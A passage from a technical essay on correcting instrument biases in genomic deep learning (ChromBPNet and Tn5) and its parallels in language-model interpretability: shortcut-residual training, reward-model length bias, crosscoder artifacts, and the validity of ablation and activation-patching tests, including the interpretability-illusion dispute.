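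| Bias logits | Large network's logits | Combined profile | Profile with the bias model unplugged |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.67, 0.09, 0.24) | (0.21, 0.21, 0.58) |
| (2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0.09, 0.24) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | (0.67, 0.09, 0.24) | (0.67, 0.09, 0.24) |

This is another gauge freedom, and freezing the bias model first is one way to fix the gauge. In the second row, the bias model has learned the real signal, so removing it deletes that signal. In the third row, it has learned nothing, so removing it leaves all of the bias in place. Pampari and colleagues found that the combined model predicted the K562 data about as well as the same network without factorization, so they needed other tests to judge the bias correction.

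### Tests of the correction

The first test was to repeat the interpretation after the correction. TF-MoDISco found no Tn5 motifs in the profile attributions for GM12878, a line of white blood cells. The motifs it found belonged to transcription factors that matter in those cells and agreed with the motifs from the counts.

The second test plants a motif in many random sequences and averages the predictions. Only the uncorrected model responded to Tn5's preferred sequences. The researchers also planted the GATA1 motif as a negative control. A bound protein shields the DNA and leaves a dip in cutting, called a footprint. GM12878 cells do not make GATA proteins, so the GATA1 motif should leave no footprint. The uncorrected model predicted one identical to the bias model's, because Tn5 reacts to the letters of the motif. The corrected model predicted no footprint.

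GATA1 is a useful control because its motif is real and appears in motif catalogues. A biologist who compared the uncorrected footprint with a list of known motifs would have counted the match as a success.

The third test compares results from the two enzymes. ATAC-seq and DNase-seq cut the same chromatin with different enzymes, so networks trained separately on them should agree once each enzyme's preferences are removed. Pampari and colleagues compared profiles at 30,000 K562 sites that both techniques had identified, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap.

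| Profiles compared | Average distance between ATAC-seq and DNase-seq |
|---|---|
| Measured | 0.81 |
| Predicted, uncorrected | 0.58 |
| Predicted, corrected | 0.26 |

The first drop, from 0.81 to 0.58, comes mostly from smoothing and has little to do with enzyme bias. Measured profiles contain few reads per position, so any network that smooths them will make them more alike. The correction accounts for the second drop, from 0.58 to 0.26. The distance between the two networks' profile attributions also fell, from 0.15 to 0.10, but the count attributions did not change.

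Agreement alone could mislead, because two models that predicted a flat profile everywhere would agree perfectly. But the corrected model still recovered detail that an independent experiment supports. For the CTCF motif in a liver cancer cell line, its scores at individual sites had a correlation above 0.89 with scores from a network trained on CTCF ChIP-seq data. Footprint depth measured by TOBIAS, an older method, had a correlation of only 0.2 with the same network's scores. The DNase-seq footprints also stayed narrower than the ATAC-seq ones, as expected from the smaller enzyme used in DNase-seq. The correction removes the effect of an enzyme's preference for certain letters but leaves other effects, such as that of the enzyme's size.

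### When the bias model is wrong

Pampari and colleagues found that closed chromatin was better than naked DNA (DNA stripped of its proteins) for learning Tn5's sequence preference, although naked DNA looks like the cleanest source. The bias model trained on naked DNA learned a somewhat different preference, with more weight on A and T at certain positions. When they used it to correct GM12878 data, the correction was incomplete, and a strong preference for G and C contaminated the remaining motifs. A bias model trained on chromatin from a different cell line did not have this problem. Tn5 apparently behaves differently on naked DNA, so its preference there is the wrong one to subtract from chromatin data.

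A small error in preparing the data can have a similar effect. To locate Tn5 cuts, researchers usually shift reads from one strand by four bases and reads from the other by five, which leaves the two strands misaligned by one base. Pampari and colleagues found that a simple network trained on data shifted this way learned a distorted Tn5 motif, and that shifting both strands by four bases corrected the distortion.

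The opposite failure, a background that contains real binding, is harder to notice afterwards because the corrected attributions look clean. If the bias model has learned a factor's motif, the large network can fit the data without learning it, and the motif can vanish from those attributions along with the enzyme's. This is best caught by inspecting the bias model before freezing it.

Some laboratories have turned these checks into rules. Weldy, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Epigenomic landscape of single vascular cells reflects developmental origin*, trained ChromBPNet models on cells from mouse blood vessels. After removing the bias model, they gave each model random sequences that contained Tn5's preferred motif, and retrained it if the predicted share of cuts at any single base exceeded 0.002. A flat profile over 1,000 bases puts 0.001 at each base, so the rule allows at most twice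 the flat level. The rule is easy to apply, but because the researchers retrained until the models passed, the test became part of the training, and a pass is weaker evidence about biases the test doesn't measure.

In *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026) used one bias model for 203 cell types. They trained it on one group of fetal heart cells and confirmed that it had learned Tn5's motifs and no transcription factor motifs. Pampari and colleagues had found that bias models can transfer between cell lines but advise checking each case. Liu and colleagues inspected the motifs from every cell type and dropped ten types whose models had mostly learned simple repetitive patterns. They also built their motif catalogue from count attributions, which Tn5's preference hardly affects, so a poor transfer would have had a limited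 effect on it.

### What other models leave in their predictions

Most sequence-to-function models don't factor out any known biases. Cakmakci and Li tested these models' predictions by hiding some letters of a DNA sequence and training a small network to guess them from a track, either measured or predicted by a model. Random guessing is right 25% of the time. The table gives the approximate accuracy for ATAC-seq in GM12878. BPNet here is ChromBPNet's large network trained without the frozen bias model.

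| Track given to the guessing network | All letters hidden | 10–20% of letters hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% |
| Measured ATAC-seq | 50% | 68% |
| Predicted by AlphaGenome or BPNet | 68–72% | 99% or more |

The measured track reveals a lot about the sequence, partly because of Tn5's preferences, but the predicted tracks reveal much more. Some gap is expected, since a prediction is an exact function of the DNA and a measurement is a noisy sample of reads. But ChromBPNet's corrected predictions are also noise-free, and the hidden letters were much harder to recover from them, at close to the level of the measured track. The letters were as easy to recover from the frozen Tn5 model's predictions as from BPNet's. Most of what makes a profile decodable therefore seems to come from the Tn5 model, which ChromBPNet removes to produce its corrected predictions.

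This suggests that an attribution of a predicted profile partly explains fine texture that the laboratory measurement doesn't contain. The accuracy scores that genomicists usually report don't show this. Cakmakci and Li found that the profiles fitted the data worse in background regions than at accessible sites, although the hidden letters were about equally easy to recover in both.

The result does not show that the corrected profiles are free of bias. They are supposed to lack something that the measured track has, so the two need not be equally decodable. The corrected predictions were also similarly decodable on accessible sites, background and shuffled DNA, whereas the measured track was more decodable at accessible sites. Cakmakci and Li call ChromBPNet a partial exception and ask readers to interpret the gap conservatively. They partly reduced it for AlphaGenome and BPNet by editing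 the finished predictions, but this made the profiles fit the data less well, especially at the strongest sites.

### A classifier trained around its shortcut

Language researchers had used nearly the same method several years earlier, on classifiers that could guess whether a premise implies a hypothesis by reading only the hypothesis. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) first trained a biased classifier on deliberately insufficient input, such as the hypothesis alone. They then froze it and added its logits to those of a full classifier during training, but used only the full classifier at test time. Clark and colleagues published a similar method the same year.

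Suppose the hypothesis contains the word "nobody" and the frozen biased classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The full classifier is untrained and gives each label 1/3. The gradient on the correct label's logit has magnitude 1 minus the predicted probability of that label. In ordinary training this is $1-1/3\approx0.67$ whichever label is correct. With the biased classifier added, the combined probability of "contradiction" is 0.90, so the magnitude is only 0.10 if that label is correct, but 0.95 if the correct label is "follows". The full classifier therefore learns mainly from examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

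Classifiers trained on the residual did better than ordinary ones on test sets designed to defeat the shortcuts, but slightly worse on the original tests. He and colleagues also added a feature that revealed the label in training but not in testing. As they added it to more of the training examples, the ordinary classifiers' accuracy fell sharply, while the accuracy of those trained on the residual stayed about the same.

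Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, tried to remove the bias from the classifier's internal representation with adversarial training, in which one part of the system learns to hide information that another part tries to use. They report that the representations "may be less biased" afterwards, with small losses in accuracy. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) tests correction methods on data with a planted word that gives away the answer. An ordinary classifier learned to look only for that word. Two correction methods overcame this completely, but only at strong settings. At weak settings the classifiers failed just as the ordinary one did. A researcher who has planted the word can easily see the failure and turn the setting up, but can measure failures caused by natural shortcuts only on test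 sets built to expose them.

For text, the harder problem is finding a counterpart to closed chromatin. A bias model for Tn5 can learn from regions where the signal of interest is nearly absent, but no comparable set of sentences has the annotators' habits without any meaning. The hypothesis alone is a fair substitute, because the label is supposed to depend on both sentences. He and colleagues also tried a biased classifier that used the words of both sentences without their order, and it was right 81% of the time on SNLI, compared with a 34% baseline. As they point out, an unordered set of words still narrows down what a sentence can mean, so this accuracy isn't all bias. Factoring out such a classifier also discourages the full one from learning some of the real signal, as in the second row of the table of logits.

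### Length in reward models

A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to give the preferred answer the higher score. Developers then use it to train a language model. People often choose the longer answer, so the reward model learns to favour length. Researchers have corrected for this in the same way, by pairing the main reward model with a small one that learns the effect of length, then discarding the small one.

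In the usual setup, the probability that answer A beats answer B is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is A's score minus B's. Suppose people choose a long answer over a short one 88% of the time, which corresponds to $d=2$. If length alone accounts for a difference of 1, the main model has to account for the other 1, so with the effect of length removed, it gives the long answer a 73% chance of winning.

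Deciding how much to assign to length is the same gauge problem as before. Longer answers are sometimes better because they include a step that shorter ones leave out, so a length model fitted to ordinary pairs will absorb some of that difference in quality. Pairs that differ only in padding would give a cleaner estimate. They would serve the same purpose as closed chromatin, because they vary the bias while holding the content fixed.

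### A base model and its fine-tuned version

A third use of the idea is to compare a language model before and after fine-tuning, the additional training that can turn a base model into a chat assistant. The base model is the known part, and researchers want to isolate what fine-tuning added.

The crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder for this comparison. It reads the activations of both models and learns one dictionary of features for the pair. Each feature $j$ has a single activation strength $f_j$ but two decoder directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If a feature's base direction has shrunk to nothing, researchers have taken this to mean that fine-tuning created the feature. The measure is

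$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right),$$

which is 1 for a feature found only in the chat model, 0 for one found only in the base model, and 0.5 when the two directions are equally long.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the original training method can produce such features when nothing new exists. That method keeps the dictionary sparse with an L1 penalty on $f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$, which causes two kinds of error.

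The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept is present in the chat model's activation with strength 1 and in the base model's with strength 0.3. Let $u$ and $v$ be the strengths that the crosscoder rebuilds. With a penalty weight of 0.6, it minimises

$$(1-u)^2+(0.3-v)^2+0.6\,(u+v).$$

The minimum is at $u=0.7$ and $v=0$. The penalty has removed the concept from the base side, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the feature looks new, even though the base model has the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength.

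In the second error, latent decoupling, a concept shared by both models appears as two model-specific ones. The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature that has a direction for each model, or with one chat-only feature and one base-only feature that are active at the same times. If each direction has length 1, the penalty is 2 per unit of activation in both cases, so it doesn't favour the correct description.

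Minder and colleagues detect these errors with a check called latent scaling. For each chat-only feature, they find the multiple of the feature that best fits the base model's activations and the multiple that best fits the chat model's, then divide the first by the second. The ratio should be near 0 for a feature that belongs only to the chat model. In the shrinkage example, the multiples are $0.3/0.7$ and $1/0.7$, so the ratio is 0.3. They then repeat the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and on the part it missed. A shrunken feature shows up in the missed part, and a decoupled one in the rebuilt part.

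An L1 crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version produced 3,176 chat-only features. Many of these had ratios like those of shared features in the rebuilt part, and some had ratios of up to about 0.5 in the missed part. Other researchers' L1 crosscoders showed similar effects. A second crosscoder used the BatchTopK design, which has no length penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, so a concept split in two takes up two places instead of one. It found fewer chat-only features, but more of them passed the test. Their ratios were nearly zero in the missed part and clearly differed from those of shared features in the rebuilt part. They included features for false information, personal questions and several reasons to refuse a request.

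Many of the apparent changes from fine-tuning were thus products of the crosscoder's training. Changing the penalty removed them without touching either language model.

### Does the bias belong to the instrument or the model?

There is a strong argument against applying this approach to language models. Tn5 is not part of the cell, but a shortcut such as judging film reviews by their exclamation marks is part of the language model, so a researcher who removes it first is no longer explaining the original model.

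ChromBPNet avoids this problem because its corrected attributions describe a different network, the large one with the bias model removed. The uncorrected network does rely on Tn5's preferred sequence, so an attribution without that sequence would be false of it. Explaining a different network is acceptable here because Pampari and colleagues want to understand the cell. Similarly, an attribution for one of the classifiers that He and colleagues trained can be fully faithful to that classifier. It becomes misleading only when someone presents it as an explanation of an ordinary classifier that still has the shortcut.

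A researcher might try to avoid the problem by keeping the shortcut and reporting it as a separate term. This works if the model in use is the combined one, with a frozen shortcut classifier inside it, because that model computes its answer from the two sets of logits. It doesn't work for a model trained in one piece. She can fit a simple shortcut model to the outputs and call the remainder the real reasoning, but many other splits add up to the same outputs, and the network may contain no parts that correspond to the two terms. Choosing between the splits takes evidence from inside the network.

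A practical way to find out whether a bias comes from the tool or the model is to change the tool and keep the model fixed. Comparing ATAC-seq with DNase-seq does this for chromatin. When the enzyme changes, Tn5's motif disappears but CTCF's stays. Comparing the two crosscoders does this for Gemma, and most of the false chat-only features disappear. An effect that survives every change of tool probably comes from the model, unless the tools share a flaw.

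By this standard, researchers can still factor out the biases of the tools they use to study a language model:

- **The probe.** A probe that finds sentiment in a network's activations may only be reading individual words. A researcher can train one probe on word identity alone, freeze it, and add its logits to those of a second probe that reads the activations. What the second one contributes is evidence of something beyond the words, provided the first has learned the words well. Otherwise the leftover word information ends up in the second probe, as Tn5's did with the naked-DNA correction.
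- **The prompt set.** If every prompt in a patching experiment has the form "The Colosseum is in", the landmark is always in the same place, and a component that responds to the position looks the same as one that responds to the landmark. No correction can separate the two afterwards. The researcher has to vary the wording so that the landmark moves.
- **The automated labeller.** A language model that writes and scores descriptions of features tends to do well on features that respond to a single word. Comparing features that are equally specific to single words removes much of that advantage. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges pairs of answers, handles its judge's taste for length similarly. Since 2024 it has had a version that fits the effect of length on the judge's choices, then reports how often each model would win if the answers were equally long.

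The labeller is the hardest of these to correct, because it is often a language model similar to the one under study. If both have learned the same mistaken association, that association can produce a feature in the model under study and also make the feature's description look right to the labeller. Replacing the labeller with a similar model wouldn't reveal this, so people would have to check some of the descriptions themselves.

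A bias in the measurements can also become part of the model. Human raters' preference for long answers distorts their ratings of quality. If a reward model learns this preference, a chat assistant trained on its rewards may write long answers as a result. Correcting for length therefore helps when comparing the quality of two assistants' answers, but it could hide the cause when investigating why an assistant rambles.

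## Intervening in the model to test an attribution

If an attribution correctly credits a stretch of DNA or an attention head with part of the output, changing that stretch or head should change the output by a matching amount. Testing this takes a few more runs of the network, and it can show that scores are wrong even when they look sensible, beat a random baseline and agree across methods. But the test can also mislead, because a network may respond to an altered input or activation in a way it never responds to a natural one.

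### Removing, inserting and moving a motif

Genomicists use the trained network in place of a laboratory and edit the DNA they give it. Nagai and colleagues describe the standard edits. Removing a motif from a real sequence tests whether the prediction depends on it. Inserting the motif into random sequences tests whether it is enough by itself. Moving it along the sequence, or changing its distance from another motif, tests whether position and spacing matter.

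One insertion proves little, because the surrounding letters also affect the prediction. Researchers therefore insert the motif into many random backgrounds and average the change, a procedure called global importance analysis. For a motif $m$ and $N$ backgrounds $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

$$G(m)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[f\left(x_k^{+m}\right)-f(x_k)\right],$$

where $x_k^{+m}$ is background $k$ with the motif written over some of its letters. Suppose three backgrounds have predicted accessibility of 1.0, 1.9 and 0.9, and the motif raises these to 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9. The differences are 1.0, 0.1 and 1.0, so the global importance is 0.7. The middle background may already have contained a copy of the motif. In 1,000 random bases, a given six-letter string turns up about 0.24 times on average on one strand, so this is common for short motifs.

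A motif's global importance depends on which other motifs the backgrounds contain. Suppose a share $q$ of them contain motif $b$. If either motif is enough to open the chromatin, inserting $a$ has an average effect of $1-q$. If both are required, the average effect is $q$. With $q=0.1$, these effects are 0.9 and 0.1, although in the second case removing $a$ from a site that has both motifs takes the output from 1 to 0. To find such interactions, researchers insert the motifs separately and together. The table shows the results in empty backgrounds for the three functions that integrated gradients could not distinguish.

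| Function | Insert $a$ | Insert $b$ | Insert both | Both minus the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b-ab$ (either is enough) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $ab$ (both needed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $(a+b)/2$ (independent halves) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The choice of background and control also affects what we can conclude from inserting a motif. If a network only counts Gs and Cs, as those trained on SP1 binding may do, inserting SP1's GC-rich motif will raise the prediction. Inserting the same letters in shuffled order would raise it just as much, which would show that the network does not recognise the motif. Even a well-controlled insertion tests only the network, and finding out whether the motif opens chromatin in a cell requires editing the cell's DNA.

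### Ablation and patching in language models

Researchers can edit a prompt in the same way, by deleting or swapping words, but to test claims about mechanism they usually edit activations. Ablation overwrites a component's output with an uninformative value to test whether the component is necessary. Activation patching can also test whether a component is sufficient, by copying its output from the Louvre prompt into the model's run on the Colosseum prompt and checking whether the model then answers "Paris".

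The choice of uninformative value can affect the result. Suppose a component's output along some direction is always between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, and later layers have adapted to that. Setting it to 0 removes the information in its variation, but also shifts the later layers' input by about 5, and the model's output may change mainly because of the shift. Replacing the activation with its average avoids this, though an average of many activations may be a value that no prompt produces. Replacing it with the activation from a randomly chosen prompt avoids both problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) lists two published methods for limiting the distortion: causal scrubbing, which resamples activations from other inputs, and optimal ablation, which searches for the replacement value that distorts the model least.

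Resampled activations are the closest counterpart to random backgrounds in DNA. Random strings of words would be a poor substitute because they don't look like ordinary text, whereas random DNA is fairly similar to the long stretches of the genome that contain few working motifs. The researcher instead takes replacement activations from other natural prompts and averages the results over many pairs of prompts. If all the prompts share one template, the average covers only one background, even if the prompts name many different landmarks.

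Researchers can check their patching code before interpreting any results. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that replacing the activations at every position of one layer changes the output by exactly as much as replacing the whole prompt, provided the two prompts have the same length and alignment and later layers read only that layer's output. If these conditions hold and the patched model does not reproduce the other prompt's output, the code has a bug.

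### Agreement and validity

An intervention tests an attribution only if the network's response to it is informative. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this into a definition of faithfulness. They first fix a family of interventions, such as masking single words, and a tolerance $\xi$. An attribution is then faithful if it meets two conditions:

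- **Agreement:** the scores predict the observed effect of each intervention to within $\xi$.
- **Validity:** the model's training prepared it for the altered states, either by including them or by explicitly regularising the model for them.

The first condition makes faithfulness depend on the chosen family of interventions, so a claim that scores are faithful is incomplete unless it names the family. For $a+b-ab$ at $(1,1)$, integrated gradients gives each input 0.5. These scores predict that removing $a$ lowers the output by 0.5, but the output does not change, so they fail for single removals unless $\xi$ is at least 0.5. They also predict that removing both inputs lowers the output by 1, which is correct. Mutagenesis gives each input a score of zero, which is right for single removals but wrong for the joint removal.

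The second condition rules out much common practice. Madsen and colleagues argue that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks are unlike anything most language models met in training, so the output mostly reflects how the model extrapolates, not the effect of the missing word. Han and Kim's CTCF classifier, for example, treated the masking symbol as evidence of binding. Their solution is to train with masks. Their Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct text with some of the words hidden, so a missing word is a familiar input. This helps people who train their own models. With someone else's model, it is safer to swap "Colosseum" for "Louvre", which keeps the prompt within ordinary English.

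Activations are harder to keep within normal bounds. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show why with a simple case. Suppose a network's activations for one class fill a disc of radius $r$. If one activation is at $(r,0)$ relative to the centre and another is at $(0,r)$, patching the second coordinate of the latter into the former gives $(r,r)$. This point is $r\sqrt2\approx1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc, although both original activations were normal. They prove that enough such patches will leave the natural region unless it is a box aligned with the coordinates. In trained networks, they found that patching along an average difference, replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions and patching a learned subspace all moved activations further from the natural distribution than natural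 samples are from one another.

An unusual activation is not always a problem. If it differs from natural activations only in a direction that does not affect the next layer, the rest of the network computes the same thing as before. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless, and call a case pernicious if the unusual activation triggers a path that natural inputs never use. They add that the harm depends on the claim being tested. A deviation that cancels out in the next matrix multiplication does not affect a claim about the layer's output, but it can undermine a claim about which individual weights produced that output.

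### Causes that removal misses

A component can matter even if ablating it changes nothing. Another component may carry the same information, so that either is enough, as in the OR function. Or a later component may change its behaviour when the first one is removed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues, who found backup components that are normally inactive and switch on when researchers ablate another component. McGrath and colleagues call this the "hydra effect", a name that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also uses.

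Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and a backup head adds 0.1. When a researcher ablates the first head, the backup head's contribution rises to 1.6. The logit difference therefore falls by only 0.5, a quarter of what the first head contributes in a normal run. An attribution of 2.0 would fail the agreement condition here, even though it correctly describes that contribution.

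If the researcher holds the backup head at 0.1 during the ablation, the difference falls by the full 2.0. Tanyel and Ayvaz similarly freeze all later attention patterns to measure how much of an effect passes through attention. But freezing creates a combination of activations that the model would never produce by itself, so the result agrees better with the attribution but is less valid. It is best to report both numbers, because 2.0 measures what the head contributes and 0.5 measures the effect of removing it.

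For plain redundancy, insertion works better than removal. If both carriers of the information are missing from the run, restoring either one brings the output back. Removal works better for components that only work together, as in the AND function, where removing one breaks the behaviour but restoring only one does nothing. Since the researcher doesn't know in advance which kind of component she has, she needs both tests. *Dead Salmons* recommends richer and more targeted interventions for the same reason, since mechanisms that are each sufficient for a behaviour also allow several incompatible circuits to explain it.

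### A patch that creates its own path

Removal can miss a real cause, and patching can produce a false one. This happens when researchers patch only part of an activation. A single direction in a layer's activations may encode a feature, so researchers project the activation onto that direction and replace only this component. If $d$ is a unit vector, $h_b$ is the activation in the run they are changing and $h_s$ the activation in the run they copy from, the patched activation is

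$$h_b+\left(d\cdot(h_s-h_b)\right)d .$$

Suppose a layer's activation is always $(s,0)$, where $s$ is −1 for one kind of prompt and 1 for the other, and the rest of the network reads only the second coordinate. The output is then always 0. The layer carries information about the prompt, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. Now suppose we run a prompt with $s=-1$ and patch in values from a prompt with $s=1$. The change from the first activation to the second is $(2,0)$.

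| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| The direction $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| The direction $(0,1)$ | $(-1,0)$ | 0 |
| The direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | $(0,1)$ | 1 |
| The direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | $(0,-1)$ | −1 |

For the diagonal direction, the projection of the change is $(2,0)\cdot(1,1)/\sqrt2=\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2$ times the direction, which is $(1,1)$. The network ignores the first coordinate, and the second never varies on real prompts. The patch turns a difference in the first into a change in the second. A researcher who saw only the fourth row would conclude that the network uses the layer's information about the type of prompt. But the patched activation $(0,1)$ never occurs naturally, and copying the whole activation from a real prompt has no effect.

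Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They call the first coordinate's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. They then found a case in GPT-2 small, using a well-studied task where a sentence names two people, repeats one of the names and breaks off where the other belongs. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that some attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues searched that MLP for a direction carrying this position information, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired.

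They measured success by how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, where 0% means no effect and more than 100% means the preference reversed on average. For comparison, they ran the same search on the residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs, where they expected to find the real signal.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
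|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later weights can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP removes almost half of the model's preference, while patching the whole activation does nothing useful. Removing the disconnected part of the direction, which the later weights ignore, eliminates most of this effect, even though patching that part alone has no effect. In the residual stream, the direction keeps most of its effect without the disconnected part. Researchers can therefore test a learned direction in two quick ways, by patching the whole activation and by patching the direction again after removing whatever the later weights ignore.

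Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLPs. This MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on later computation. Some of that activity is likely to vary with the feature a researcher is studying, and DAS can then combine it with a dormant direction.

### The dispute over the illusion

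Researchers who had developed DAS rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) make three objections in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

Wu and colleagues argue that the test can reject a genuine direction. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated the illusion with a network that turns its input $x$ into three hidden values $(x,0,x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The signal passes through the third value, so the genuine direction is $(0,0,1)$. Wu and colleagues split this direction into $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, which has no effect on the output, and $(0,0.4,0.2)$, which determines the output. When they patch an input of 5 into an input of 1, the genuine direction gives 5, but they calculate that the second part alone gives only 1.8. By Makelov and colleagues' standard, the genuine direction would then be an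 illusion.

The value of 1.8 depends on leaving the readable part at its shortened length of about 0.45. Patching along a direction means replacing a projection, which requires a vector of length 1. Rescaled to $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, the readable part gives 5, so the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but here it makes it smaller. Their example does expose a weakness in the test, because the illusory direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, has the same rescaled readable part and also passes. The test can't separate the two directions in a network whose output reads only one direction. GPT-2's MLP output has 768 dimensions, which leaves more room for the readable parts to differ.

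Their broader objection is that such directions aren't deceptive. They regard it as a plain fact about the geometry of representations that activations vary along directions later layers partly ignore. On this view, a working patch would reveal causal structure that the network has but doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for their small network, where rotating the hidden layer swaps the illusory direction and the genuine one. But they reply that the same rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix an MLP's activations with those of the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

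Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak because patching along the learned MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. DAS reached about 85% in Wu and colleagues' own work on a different model and task, and they interpret the 4.2% as a sign that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components usually share a signal. Three components with this effect would change the answer together, although none would alone.

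Much of the disagreement is about which claim a successful patch is meant to support. The patch proves that someone can change GPT-2's output by writing to this direction. But the −8% result for the whole MLP counts heavily against the claim that GPT-2 itself uses the direction to pass on the order of the names. The MLP could still contain two real signals that cancel exactly, which would also leave the whole activation with no effect. Makelov and colleagues doubt this because their results suggest that every MLP between two communicating components has a usable direction, and exact cancellation in all of them would be a strange coincidence.

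### Directions that do better than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz put the illusion into a more general setting. To a first approximation, a patch that adds $v$ to an activation changes the output by $w\cdot v$, where $w$ is the gradient of the output. Let $\Delta=h_s-h_b$. Patching along a unit vector $d$ then has the effect $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$, and over a full set of perpendicular directions $d_1,\dots,d_n$ these effects add up to the effect of patching everything:

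$$\sum_{j}(w\cdot d_j)(d_j\cdot\Delta)=w\cdot\Delta .$$

One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the others together push the output back. The two diagonal rows of the example, with outputs of 1 and −1, add up to the 0 of the whole activation. If the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$ is $\theta$, the largest effect that a single direction can have, relative to the whole, is

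$$\frac12\left(1+\frac1{\cos\theta}\right).$$

This ratio is 1 when $\theta$ is 0°, 1.5 at 60° and about 3.4 at 80°. The best direction lies halfway between $w$, which the output reads, and $\Delta$, the change the input causes, so it differs from both unless $\theta$ is 0°. The illusion is the extreme case, where $\theta$ is 90°. Patching the whole activation then has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still does.

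The usual way of training distributed alignment search (DAS) rewards any increase in the effect, even beyond what the model itself produces. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, DAS with the usual cross-entropy objective found a direction just before the output with 3.0 times the effect of changing the entire prompt. Nothing in an ordinary run of the network produces an effect that large. When Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained the direction across fourteen models to match the effect of changing the whole prompt, most of the excess disappeared. They report that on CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by their effect on the output, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. That lead comes from the excess effect and doesn't show that DAS found a better location.

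In Makelov and colleagues' residual stream result, the learned direction also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). The extra 17 points shouldn't count as evidence for the direction, though they don't make it false. In the middle of a network, patching the whole activation at only some of the positions can itself have more effect than changing the prompt. In Pythia-410m, this restored about 120% of the prompt's effect on a sentiment task. The fair comparison is therefore with the whole activation at the same positions.

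### Detecting a path that only the patch uses

The whole-activation comparison catches a direction whose effect is too large, but not a patch that has a plausible effect for the wrong reason. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which patches those are. Liu and Chen got round this by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. They set each added unit's threshold just above the highest value reached on any of their test prompts, so the unit stays inactive on all of them. An intervention that pushes the activations beyond their normal range can switch it on. To find out whether a successful intervention depended on the pathways, they removed them and checked whether the answer flipped.

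They first tried the obvious warning sign, the distance between the patched activation and normal ones. They scored each measure by how often it ranks a patch that succeeded through the wrong mechanism above one that succeeded through the right mechanism, so 0.5 is chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest normal activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than chance, because patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to normal activations than patches that worked properly. Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much the activations normally vary in each direction, scored from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the model, the task and the kind of pathway.

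This is a problem for software that relies on distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for interpreting reward models, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance is above 2, and treats it as pernicious if the patch also has at least 10% of the original effect. The threshold is also questionable. For Gaussian activations with $n$ dimensions, this distance is typically about $\sqrt n$, so an ordinary activation with 768 dimensions would score about 28. Unless the library rescales the distance, it will flag nearly every activation.

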